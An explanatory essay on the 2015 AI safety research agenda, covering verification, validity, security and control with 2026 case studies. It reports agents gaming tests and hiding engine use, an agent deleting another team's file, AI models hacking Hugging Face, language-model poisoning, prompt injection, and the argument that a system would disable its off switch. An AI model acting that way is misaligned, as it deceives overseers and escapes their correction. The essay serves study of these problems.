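In the January passage, the drafters called for research into "methods for making strong statements about the performance of machine learning algorithms". They suggested building on Bayesian quadrature, a way of calculating integrals that also estimates the error in the result.

The most likely explanation is an editing slip. The drafters may have moved the passage from validity to verification without correcting the reference, and later cut it for the magazine. No surviving draft confirms this. The survey refers back to a somewhat different subject, the generalisation of concepts, which it doesn't discuss under near-term validity either.

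The reliability of learned behaviour could reasonably be placed under either verification or validity. Proving a learning guarantee is verification. Checking whether a new hospital's scans come from the same distribution as the training scans is validity, and so is asking whether the network learned to recognise pneumonia or only which hospital a scan came from. The document separates what a proof establishes from what it leaves open, and generalisation involves both. As a result, the near-term agenda in the magazine treats the reliability of learned behaviour only as a difficulty for verification.

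Richard Mallah, who had contributed to the 2015 text, gave the subject a clearer place in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a map of the whole field. He put "robustness to distributional shift" under validation, his name for validity, and kept proofs about machine-learning components under verification. He also rewrote the sentence with the faulty reference so that it no longer refers back to anything. He suggested training on more varied data as one remedy for distribution shift, but noted that developers often don't know in advance how the inputs will change. He also listed building learning systems that satisfy a well-defined contract, as programmers do with ordinary software, which would state φ explicitly.

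### The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt

Research Priorities illustrates a wrong requirement ψ with an example from Russell's textbook. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner asks it to clean up as much dirt as possible. Because the robot can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. If the room contains 100 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans it up once scores 100 grams, while one that collects the same dirt ten times scores 1,000. The requirement should have been about the cleanliness of the floor, not the amount of dirt collected.

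The corrected requirement is better but still incomplete, because a robot scored only on clean floors would also do well by keeping the children out of the room. Russell and his co-authors note that such errors are common in ordinary software, where writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

*Research Priorities* concludes that nobody can verify the specification itself, since "beneficial" has no formal definition. If somebody wrote one, engineers could try to prove that the specification implies it, but a person would eventually have to judge whether a formal definition matches what people want.

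Formal tools can still expose a bad specification. A program that searches for the highest-scoring behaviour in a simulated room would find the dumping trick before anyone built the robot, and a person would see at once that something was wrong. Katz and colleagues found a faulty requirement in much this way when they checked the collision-avoidance networks. But a search can find only flaws that show up in the simulation, so if the simulated room has no children, the search won't reveal that the robot would shut children out.

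### Goals that nobody can write down

The long-term part of Research Priorities considers agents that act across many domains, for which people could hardly write ψ at all. Its example is a goal that covers an entire body of law. It argues that even a literal translation of the law is far beyond anyone's ability and would work badly, because lawmakers expect people to interpret the law flexibly. The magazine version adds that human interpreters presumably already share the values behind the law, which an artificial agent may lack.

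One proposal is to state requirements in terms of learned concepts. If a system could reliably learn a concept such as "person", people might use it to define the system's tasks and limits, as in the rule "do not injure a person". This would make ψ easier to write, but ψ would have its intended meaning only if the concept still worked under distribution shift, in surroundings unlike any in the training data.

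Another is to have the system infer what people want by watching what they do, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose a woman can walk home by a short dark path or a longer lit street, and she takes the street nine times out of ten. A common model of imperfectly rational choice puts the probability of choosing the street at

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is how much more she values the street than the path. A probability of 0.9 gives Δ = ln 9, or about 2.2, so the system concludes that she cares about lighting more than about time. If she simply forgets that the path exists on most days, the conclusion is wrong, although the observations are the same.

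Preference inference thus replaces the task of writing ψ with an assumption φ about how people choose. In the January 2015 version, the system was to treat the person it watched as a reinforcement learner. In the magazine version later that year, it was to treat the person as "rational or nearly rational". The drafters also mentioned approaches that use other models of human thinking. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* lists further drawbacks of learning ethics from people. The result may be hard for people to inspect, and the system may misread the context of what it observes or fit its examples too closely.

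### Goodhart's law

The third long-term problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. It matters most for *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens whatever earns a higher numerical reward. Russell and his co-authors predicted that very capable and general systems would "attempt to manipulate or directly control their reward signals". This would be worse than what the vacuum cleaner does, because the vacuum cleaner still collects real dirt instead of tampering with the scale that weighs it.

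This behaviour is now common, and researchers call it *reward hacking*, a term they use both for exploiting a badly chosen measure and for tampering with the measurement. Rogero recounts a harmless example of the first kind from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company trained a second model to reward answers with a "Nerdy" personality. This model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so ChatGPT learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of these answers to train new models, which strengthened the habit.

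There is also some evidence that optimising harder for a score produces more of this behaviour. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Kunvar Thaman measured how often AI agents exploited flaws in tasks that required tools. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The rate for DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model, was 0.6%. The comparison between the two DeepSeek models is only one pair, so it is suggestive at most. In another experiment that Rogero describes, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, gave the model o3 conflicting information about what its users wanted and what the grading program would reward. o3 strongly favoured the grading program, and more so as training went on.

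### Two measured cases from 2026

Cheating by a model can greatly distort measurements of its ability. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of a secret test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

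The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours |

The model appears more than twenty times as capable when ψ is "the answer passes the check" as when ψ is "the model solves the task as intended". METR considered none of the figures reliable. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

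The other case concerns the wording of ψ. In November 2026, Hoang repeated an experiment in which a model plays chess against a very strong program (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*). The instructions described the game as a test of "your ability to play chess", and a chess engine was available on the same computer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never disclosed the engine in its final report. Hoang then linked the instructions to a short definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning. The model didn't use the engine in any of the next five games.

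Five games are too few to show that the problem is gone. A model that still cheated in four games out of ten would play five clean games in a row about 8% of the time. But the drop from 20 out of 20 is much too large to be chance, and it suggests that the instructions were partly at fault. A model trained to use tools can be expected to treat them as part of its abilities, though this doesn't excuse using an engine without disclosing it.

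Programming tests give similar evidence. *EvilGenie* (2025), by Jonathan Gabor, Jayson Lynch and Jonathan Rosenfeld, looked for agents that hard-code the tests, meaning they write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without computing them. Three commercial agents did this on 0 to 2.1% of clearly specified problems and on 22 to 44% of ambiguous ones. The percentages for ambiguous problems are all multiples of one ninth, so they probably come from very few problems.

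Clearer instructions don't always help. In tests that METR ran in 2025, models cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, and in 95% when the prompt asked them to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. "Please do not reward hack" lowered the rate to 70%. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Seven leading agents took the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and a prompt that stressed valid results reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted solutions that they had recognised as invalid, which an ambiguous ψ cannot explain.

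### Whether better models solve the problem

In *SpecBench* (2026), Bingchen Zhao and colleagues measured almost directly the gap between a written requirement and its purpose. They gave programming agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then ran hidden tests of uses that the specification implied. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Stronger models were better at inferring what the tests were for and had a smaller gap, but even the strongest did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

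The newest models from some companies rarely cheat in standard tests. In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system satisfied the request literally, like the vacuum cleaner, by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

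A difference this large suggests that developers can greatly reduce the obvious forms of cheating. It is weaker evidence about harder tasks. Cheating declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but Gabor and his co-authors couldn't rule out that it had merely moved to more difficult problems. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, distinguishes several kinds of reward hacking, from hard-coded tests to tampering with the test environment, and advises against combining them into one rate.

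METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it showed that people could still detect such behaviour. If later models appeared to cheat much less, METR wrote, they might only have learned to hide it better, and testers couldn't tell without deep access to the company's internal systems. Goodhart's law also applies to scores on tests for cheating.

### Whether validity is only what proof leaves over

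Russell and his co-authors define validity by exclusion, as whatever goes wrong even though the system meets its formal requirements, so one could argue that it isn't a field. Icy roads, machine ethics, goblins and forgetful pedestrians have little in common, and no single method deals with all of them. In Mallah's 2017 map, verification takes up about three pages and validation about nineteen, covering topics that include common sense, developmental psychology and the safety of simulated brains. Engineers can prove that a system has a particular property, but it is hard to say what they would have to do to show that it is valid.

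Suppose engineers have correctly proved that φ implies ψ for the system they are running. If people still don't get the outcome they want, either φ was false or ψ did not guarantee that outcome. Checking φ requires examining the world, for instance by measuring friction or comparing scans from different hospitals, while checking ψ requires asking people what they wanted the system for.

The reply is weaker for trained models, because it assumes that somebody wrote φ and ψ down. The pneumonia networks can count as either kind of failure, because their φ was false at a new hospital and their ψ, agreement with the labels, rewarded them for recognising hospitals. But the distinction can still guide a developer. If the makers of such a network had written "all scans come from these hospitals" as their φ, they would have known to test it elsewhere before doctors relied on it.

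## Security: manipulation by unauthorised parties

The assumptions φ behind a proof can be false by accident, as on an icy road, or because somebody deliberately made them false. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* covers deliberate interference, or "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties", under a separate heading, security. The contents page of *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* summarises the same field with the question "How can I prevent unauthorized access?" This question is narrower than the definition, because people can manipulate a machine without gaining access to it. The near-term text on security deals mostly with preventing unauthorised access.

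### What the near-term text covers

The three-paragraph passage opens with the predictions that AI systems in critical roles would make up a growing share of what attackers can target, and that attackers would probably use machine learning themselves.

Most of the detail concerns ordinary programming errors. One example is Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in April 2014 in OpenSSL, a program that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. A visitor could send a server a short piece of text, overstate its length and ask for it back. The server didn't check the length, so it returned the text along with up to 64 kilobytes of the adjacent memory, which could include passwords.

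As a remedy, Russell and his co-authors pointed to SAFE, a DARPA programme to design secure hardware and software together. In such a computer, every piece of data carries a label, which the machine checks against a set of rules as it works. A rule that lets a program read only its own block of memory would guard against bugs like Heartbleed. They conceded that this design can't remove every flaw, because verification is "only as strong as the assumptions" behind the specification.

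The other example, the "Bash Bug" of September 2014, came from confusing data with instructions, not from a program reading memory that it shouldn't have. Bash is a program that carries out typed commands on many servers. It also accepted certain data from outside, and if somebody added a command to the end of that data, Bash ran it. A label system could stop this only with a further rule that data from outside never becomes a command.

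The rest of the passage treats machine learning as a tool for defenders. It cites a doctoral thesis from 2000 on detecting intruders by their unusual behaviour, a 2011 paper on sorting malicious programs by what they do, and a 2004 paper on learning which properties of a program point to hidden errors. It ends by noting that AI systems working together over a network have to decide how far to trust one another, for instance by keeping a record of each system's past behaviour.

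Attackers can also target each of these tools. A criminal who knows what behaviour a detector looks for will write malware that avoids that behaviour, and one who can influence the detector's training data may train it to ignore his programs. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" didn't discuss attacks on the learned model itself.

### The literature they did not cite

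None of the 95 references in the January 2015 document is about attacks on learned models, and the security passages of the magazine version cite no such work either. The longer survey cites Szegedy's paper, but under long-term control rather than security. It asks how the instability of deep learning would affect agents trained by reinforcement learning, and suggests requiring an agent to have "at least two distinct perspectives" on a situation before classifying it. A second neural network may not be distinct enough, since Szegedy and colleagues had found that the same altered picture often fools separately trained networks.

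Researchers had been working on such attacks for more than ten years. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described spam filtering as a game in which the filter learns which words indicate spam, spammers change their wording, and the filter becomes less accurate even though its program has not changed. Dalvi and colleagues calculated the spammer's best response to a given filter and then built a filter that accounted for it. In their experiments, this filter did much better than one trained in the usual way.

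*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gave the field much of its vocabulary. It distinguished *causative* attacks, which change what a model learns by interfering with its training data, from *exploratory* attacks, which look for weaknesses in a trained model. It also separated attacks that let something harmful through from attacks that cause so many false alarms that people switch the system off. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) showed how an attacker could systematically search for changes that get a malicious PDF file past a detector.

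The drafters could easily have found this work. Dalvi's group was at the University of Washington, as were Weld and Etzioni, whose warning about autonomous agents the document quotes. Barreno's group was at Berkeley, like Russell. The drafters stressed that their examples were not exhaustive, and one project that the Institute funded later in 2015 addressed imperceptible changes to images. But attacks on learned models fit the words "intentional manipulation" at least as well as anything the security passage mentions.

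### How small changes add up

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple algebraic explanation of how a change too small to see can make an image classifier mislabel a picture of a panda.

A linear classifier multiplies each input value *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results. Suppose that a positive total means "panda", and that somebody may change each input value by at most ε. The most damaging change moves every value by ε in whichever direction lowers the total. The total then falls by

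ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|) = ε*nm*

where *n* is the number of input values and *m* the average size of the weights. The change to each value stays the same however large the picture is, but the fall in the total grows in proportion to *n*.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and each value moves by 1/255 of its range in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. A picture that scored 4 as a panda would then score −1.9.

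Random noise of the same strength barely changes the total, because about half of the changes raise it and the other half lower it. The remainder is typically proportional to the square root of *n*, which is 388 here, so the total moves by about 0.015. A classifier can therefore do well on thousands of noisy pictures and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise.

Many parts of a deep network are nearly linear. A ReLU, for instance, is linear on either side of zero, and for small changes to its input the network behaves much like a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues supported this by showing that a single step, in a direction calculated by treating the network as linear, was enough to fool networks. Training a handwritten-digit classifier on pictures altered this way reduced its error on such pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%.

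The argument explains how tiny changes can have a large effect, but not why networks give weight to patterns people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trained a network on slightly altered pictures with labels that looked wrong to any person but matched the alterations. The network still classified many ordinary pictures correctly. The invisible patterns therefore carry information about what is in a picture, and training a network only for accuracy favours using them.

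### Who is unauthorised?

The 2015 definition requires the manipulation to be intentional and the manipulator to be unauthorised. Both conditions are clearly met when a burglar guesses a password, but it is much harder to tell whether they are met when the target is a learned model.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier misread the sign in 84.8% of the video frames. They had trained the classifier themselves, so the figure doesn't show how a commercial self-driving car would have performed.

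When a vandal puts a sticker on a stop sign to make a car misread it, "intentional" describes the manipulation more usefully than "unauthorised". The vandal has no permission to alter the sign, but he never touches the car. "Unauthorised" cannot mean "without the car owner's permission" either, because every pedestrian and every other driver influences the car without it. If snow had covered the same part of the sign, the misreading would be a failure of validity, caused by a false φ about what stop signs look like. The difference matters to an engineer because snow falls more or less at random, while a vandal can look for the worst place for a sticker. Verification offers limited help, because most proofs about image classifiers cover tiny changes, and a sticker changes a small part of the picture a great deal.

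Poisoned training data is harder still to fit into the definition. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 planted documents were enough to give language models a hidden fault. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, produced in response to a certain phrase.

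Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. Someone who publishes a poisoned page does not break into anything, because the developer chooses to use it. The poisoner may even be an authorised person whom the developer pays to label data. Poisoning is also a problem for verification and validity. Sample-size guarantees assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the cases in use, and planted examples violate that assumption. Ordinary tests miss a fault that appears only after a phrase no tester thinks to try.

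Manipulation can also come from someone who is allowed to use the system. Suppose the hospital's medicine dispenser now understands speech, and a nurse tells it that a doctor has approved a double dose. The machine should obey only if this is true, but it hears the same words either way. Chatbot users do something similar when they talk a model out of its safeguards. One could call the nurse unauthorised to obtain this dose, just as an employee with a valid password may have no right to read the payroll. But an operating system can look up the employee's rights in a list, while a language model can often judge only by the wording of the request.

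If the nurse is honest but mistaken, the problem is one of validity. It is also one of control, because if nobody can persuade the machine, a nurse may be unable to correct it in an emergency.

Finally, suppose an agent searching the web for a hotel opens a page with instructions for it to send the user's details elsewhere. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. It fits the definition best of all these cases, since the page's author intends the manipulation and the user hasn't authorised it. Yet it doesn't involve unauthorised access, because the author only wrote on his own page, which the agent then opened.

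The cause is the same as in the Bash Bug. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of the page as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from data. The 2015 remarks on trust come closest to anticipating this problem, but a record of past behaviour isn't enough to establish trust, because a reputable hotel site may also display reviews written by strangers. The case also involves validity if the designers assumed that every instruction comes from the user.

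In July 2026, AI models were the unauthorised party. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apparently no person had intended the intrusion, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner.

Russell and his co-authors addressed such cases only in their long-term section, where they wanted computer security to cover attacks "from 'within' a system". The longer survey lists questions about containers for AI systems, such as how to spread a system over many machines "without risk of accidentally connecting it to the internet" and which alarms should trigger a shutdown. It also notes that researchers would have to want to use a container, so it should not slow their work down much. These questions were meant for superintelligent machines, but they became practical well before any existed.

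### Software flaws and hidden instructions in 2026

The prediction that attackers would use AI has come true. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell both AI models and cyber defences, so they had a commercial interest in the warning. The signatories also said that defenders can use the same models to find and fix old weaknesses.

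The 2015 document mentioned tools for finding flaws but not the work of repairing them. Finding a flaw with AI helps defenders only once someone repairs it, and until then an attacker with a similar model may find it too.

Researchers use simulated tasks to measure how well agents resist hidden instructions. *AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, gives agents 97 realistic tasks, such as handling email or online banking, and 629 security tests in which the data they read contains planted instructions. It records how often an agent completes its tasks without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often it does what the attacker wanted. All three figures are needed because an agent could avoid obeying attackers by refusing every task.

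A low success rate for a single attack can be misleading, because attackers may try again. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that, in one such test against its model Claude Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt and about a third of the time with ten. If the attempts were independent, the success rate with ten would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The measured rate is lower, probably because the model resists some kinds of attack every time.

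Attackers also adapt to defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A test with a fixed set of attacks therefore measures resistance only to known attacks, a problem that Dalvi and colleagues had described for spam filters.

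A more promising approach resembles SAFE's labels. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues had one model turn the user's request into a plan without seeing any outside text. A second model read the web pages and emails but couldn't use any tools. The software that carried out the plan tracked where each piece of data came from and blocked actions that broke its rules. The system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The proof covers where data can go but not whether it is true, so a dishonest hotel page could still mislead the user about the price.

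### Does cryptography favour defenders?

Russell and his co-authors thought it unclear whether AI would make security easier or harder in the long run, but wrote that, from a cryptographic perspective, "it appears that this conflict favors defenders over attackers". They gave no reason, but may have been thinking that lengthening a secret key adds far more work for an attacker than for a defender.

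A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and one a million times faster would still need ten million years. Doubling the key to 256 bits multiplies the attacker's work by another 2¹²⁸, but in AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, it increases the number of scrambling rounds only from 10 to 14. The defender therefore benefits when both sides have more computing power.

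This holds only if trying every key is the best available attack. The assumption matters most for public-key cryptography, which lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and seem hard to solve. The security theorems have the same form as the ones in verification, stating that if the problem is hard (φ), then nobody can break the scheme (ψ). Nobody has proved φ for any of these problems, and doing so would also settle the P versus NP question. A new mathematical method could therefore break a scheme that faster computers can't.

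AI has become good at mathematics, and in July 2026 it began to be used against cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is an improved attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds, which cryptographers study to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Neither attack affected any system in use.

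The two results differ in how easily outsiders can check them. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it works. A subtle speedup of an attack, like the one against AES, may need a formal proof, and people still have to check that the right theorem was proved.

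Green also thought that AI had become good at this at a nearly ideal time. He observes, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the world is already replacing its older public-key methods with *post-quantum* ones, which rely on newer problems, so any weakness found now can still influence the choice. He made an exception in case AI might undermine all the hard problems, or we live in "Minicrypt". This is the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which secret-key encryption works but public-key encryption is impossible. In such a world, longer keys would still protect defenders, but two strangers on the internet would have no safe way to agree on a key.

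On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US agency for codebreaking and secure communications, and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Unlike Heartbleed, which OpenSSL's programmers fixed with a patch, these weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so users have to replace the affected methods.

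The companies consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. They say that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. They also say that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the structures behind several of those standards. Before the companies' statement, NIST (2026) had said that it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its standards.

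A weakness in encryption can be serious without posing an immediate threat. If an attack reduced the work of breaking a key from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, cryptographers would call it a serious weakness, yet the computer in the earlier example would still need about 40,000 years. Outsiders can't tell whether the new weaknesses are of this kind, because the companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticises the government for leaving the public to guess which encryption is affected. He thinks this leads to panic and expensive, badly planned upgrades. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

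The 2015 remark still holds for secret keys, but it was too general. For public-key methods, much depends on who finds a weakness first and how quickly everybody else can switch to new methods. This time defenders were probably ahead, since the companies told the government before the public and now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. But they can't be sure that nobody else had found the same weaknesses, and switching won't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and can decrypt later. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now depends more on agility, the ability to change algorithms quickly, than on trust in any one algorithm.

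Russell and his co-authors concluded from their remark that people should "pursue effective defense research wholeheartedly". People now dispute whether AI companies may do this research. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that people come to trust cryptographic systems when attempts to break them fail, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. Soghoian also considers a halt unwise and unworkable. But his post, updated on 7 December, refers to a Reuters report that the NSA has already halted the companies' AI research into cryptography and has proposed rules for future work.

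## Control: correcting a system after it starts to run

Engineers use verification, validity and security to keep a system from going wrong, and control to correct it when it goes wrong anyway. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* sums up control with the question "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" Engineers have to make the fix while the system is already in use.

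Engineers also use "control" to refer to *control theory*, the mathematics of devices that measure a quantity and keep pushing it towards a target, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Russell and his co-authors mention this theory under verification, because its methods may help to prove things about systems that adapt. A thermostat set to 40°C by mistake may work perfectly by the standards of control theory, but control in the 2015 sense depends on whether the people in the room can turn it down.

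### Dividing the work

The near-term passage on control has five sentences, mostly about vehicles and weapons. It says that keeping some human control over such systems "may be desirable", with a person either *in the loop* or *on the loop*. A nurse is in the loop if the hospital's medicine dispenser prepares each dose and waits for her to confirm it, and on the loop if it dispenses by itself while she watches and can stop it.

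Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, in a 2000 paper that the document cites, ranked ten levels of automation, from full human control to full autonomy. At one level, the machine gives a person a limited time to object before it acts. Thirty seconds may be enough for a nurse standing at the dispenser, but she cannot object in time if she is with a patient down the corridor.

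A person who must confirm everything slows the system down, so *Research Priorities* also calls for research on applying human judgement "efficiently to the highest-value decisions". Suppose a pharmacist can check only ten of the 500 orders an automated dispenser fills each day. The dispenser gets 4% of vitamin orders wrong, and each mistake does 1 unit of harm. It gets only 1% of morphine orders wrong, but each mistake does 1,000 units of harm. Checking a vitamin order prevents 0.04 units of harm on average, and checking a morphine order prevents 10. She should therefore check the morphine orders, even though the dispenser makes fewer mistakes with them. This method depends on knowing the error rates, which are hardest to estimate for unusual orders. Paul Christiano received one of the Institute's 2015 grants for work on a similar problem, which later agendas call scalable oversight.

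### Handing a vehicle back to its driver

The document calls automated vehicles a "test-bed" for transferring control between machines and people. The transfer is difficult because a driver whose car has been driving itself for an hour may be looking at a phone when they need to take over.

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers take to resume control of an automated car in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). They put 26 people in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 mph (113 km/h) and sometimes prompted them to take over. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds with nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when busy with another task. The slowest response took 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

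These handovers were not urgent, and most people would probably react faster in an emergency. But a driver who grabs the wheel at once may not yet understand what is wrong. Designers also can't plan for the median driver, because half of drivers are slower.

The car therefore has to predict its own failure and ask for help well before it happens. On the icy road, a request at the edge of the ice would come too late even for a driver who reacts quickly. But if the car can predict the ice early enough to hand over in time, it could often just slow down by itself.

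Driverless cars avoid the handover, and the company and the authorities have the power to correct them. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A pause like this corrects a whole fleet at once, which no driver could do, but it comes only after something has gone wrong.

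### Human control of weapons

The 2015 document leaves the definition of "meaningful human control" over weapons as an open question for law and ethics. It cites articles on the subject by Heather Roff, who received one of the 2015 grants to study it. The word "meaningful" is there because a person's presence isn't enough. An operator who has two seconds to approve a target and sees only the machine's summary is formally in the loop but can do little except agree. A useful definition would have to specify how much time and independent information the operator needs.

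In 2026 a US dispute also raised the question of who should have this control. Anthropic had sought assurances that nobody would use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by 2–1.

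According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. The developer's ability to change a model after delivery is a means of control in the 2015 sense, but the Pentagon saw it as a security problem. The 2015 document calls for human control but does not specify who should have it.

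### Why a system might resist correction

A car doesn't object when its driver takes the wheel. The long-term part of the document deals with systems that might, and its argument has four premises:

1. The system chooses whichever actions best advance its task.
2. The task is less likely to succeed if people switch the system off or give it a different task.
3. Some of the actions open to the system make such an intervention less likely.
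4. The system is capable enough to work this out.

It follows that the system will take such actions unless they lower its expected score overall. In Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot scores 10 for fetching a cup of coffee, and there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 9.5 if it leaves the switch alone. If it disables the switch and loses 0.1 for the time this takes, its score is 9.9. The robot would therefore disable the switch even if it had no fear of death.

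The third and fourth premises are false for ordinary software, so nobody expects a thermostat to resist correction. The first is the most doubtful for trained networks, because nobody writes a goal into them. Neth (2025) notes in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. But training that rewards finished tasks may still produce behaviour close to following such a rule, which is all the argument requires.

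### Corrigible systems

The document calls systems that don't resist such changes *corrigible*, a term it takes from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. The paper's definition is stricter. A corrigible system must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or switch it off, and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or report them, and any systems it builds must also be corrigible.

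An obvious method is to compensate the system for being switched off. Suppose it scores 10 for its normal work and *c* for shutting down when people press the off button, and there is a 50% chance that they will press it.

- If *c* is 0, the system expects a score of 5. Paying 1 to block the button raises this to 9.
- If *c* is 20, the system expects 15. Paying 1 to make sure that somebody presses the button raises this to 19, so the system might do harm on purpose to provoke people into pressing it.
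- If *c* is 10, the system expects 10 either way, and paying for a change only lowers its score.

The last arrangement, called *utility indifference*, removes both incentives, but it also leaves the system with no reason to repair a broken button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that the balance is also fragile. If the system can put the button's parts to slightly better use, it scores above 10 by dismantling the button.

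Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for a solution. The system must shut down when people press the shutdown button, must not cause or prevent the press, must pass this behaviour on to any system it builds, and must otherwise do its normal work. They knew of no design that met all five. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley proved three theorems that help explain why. The theorems show that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the button, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

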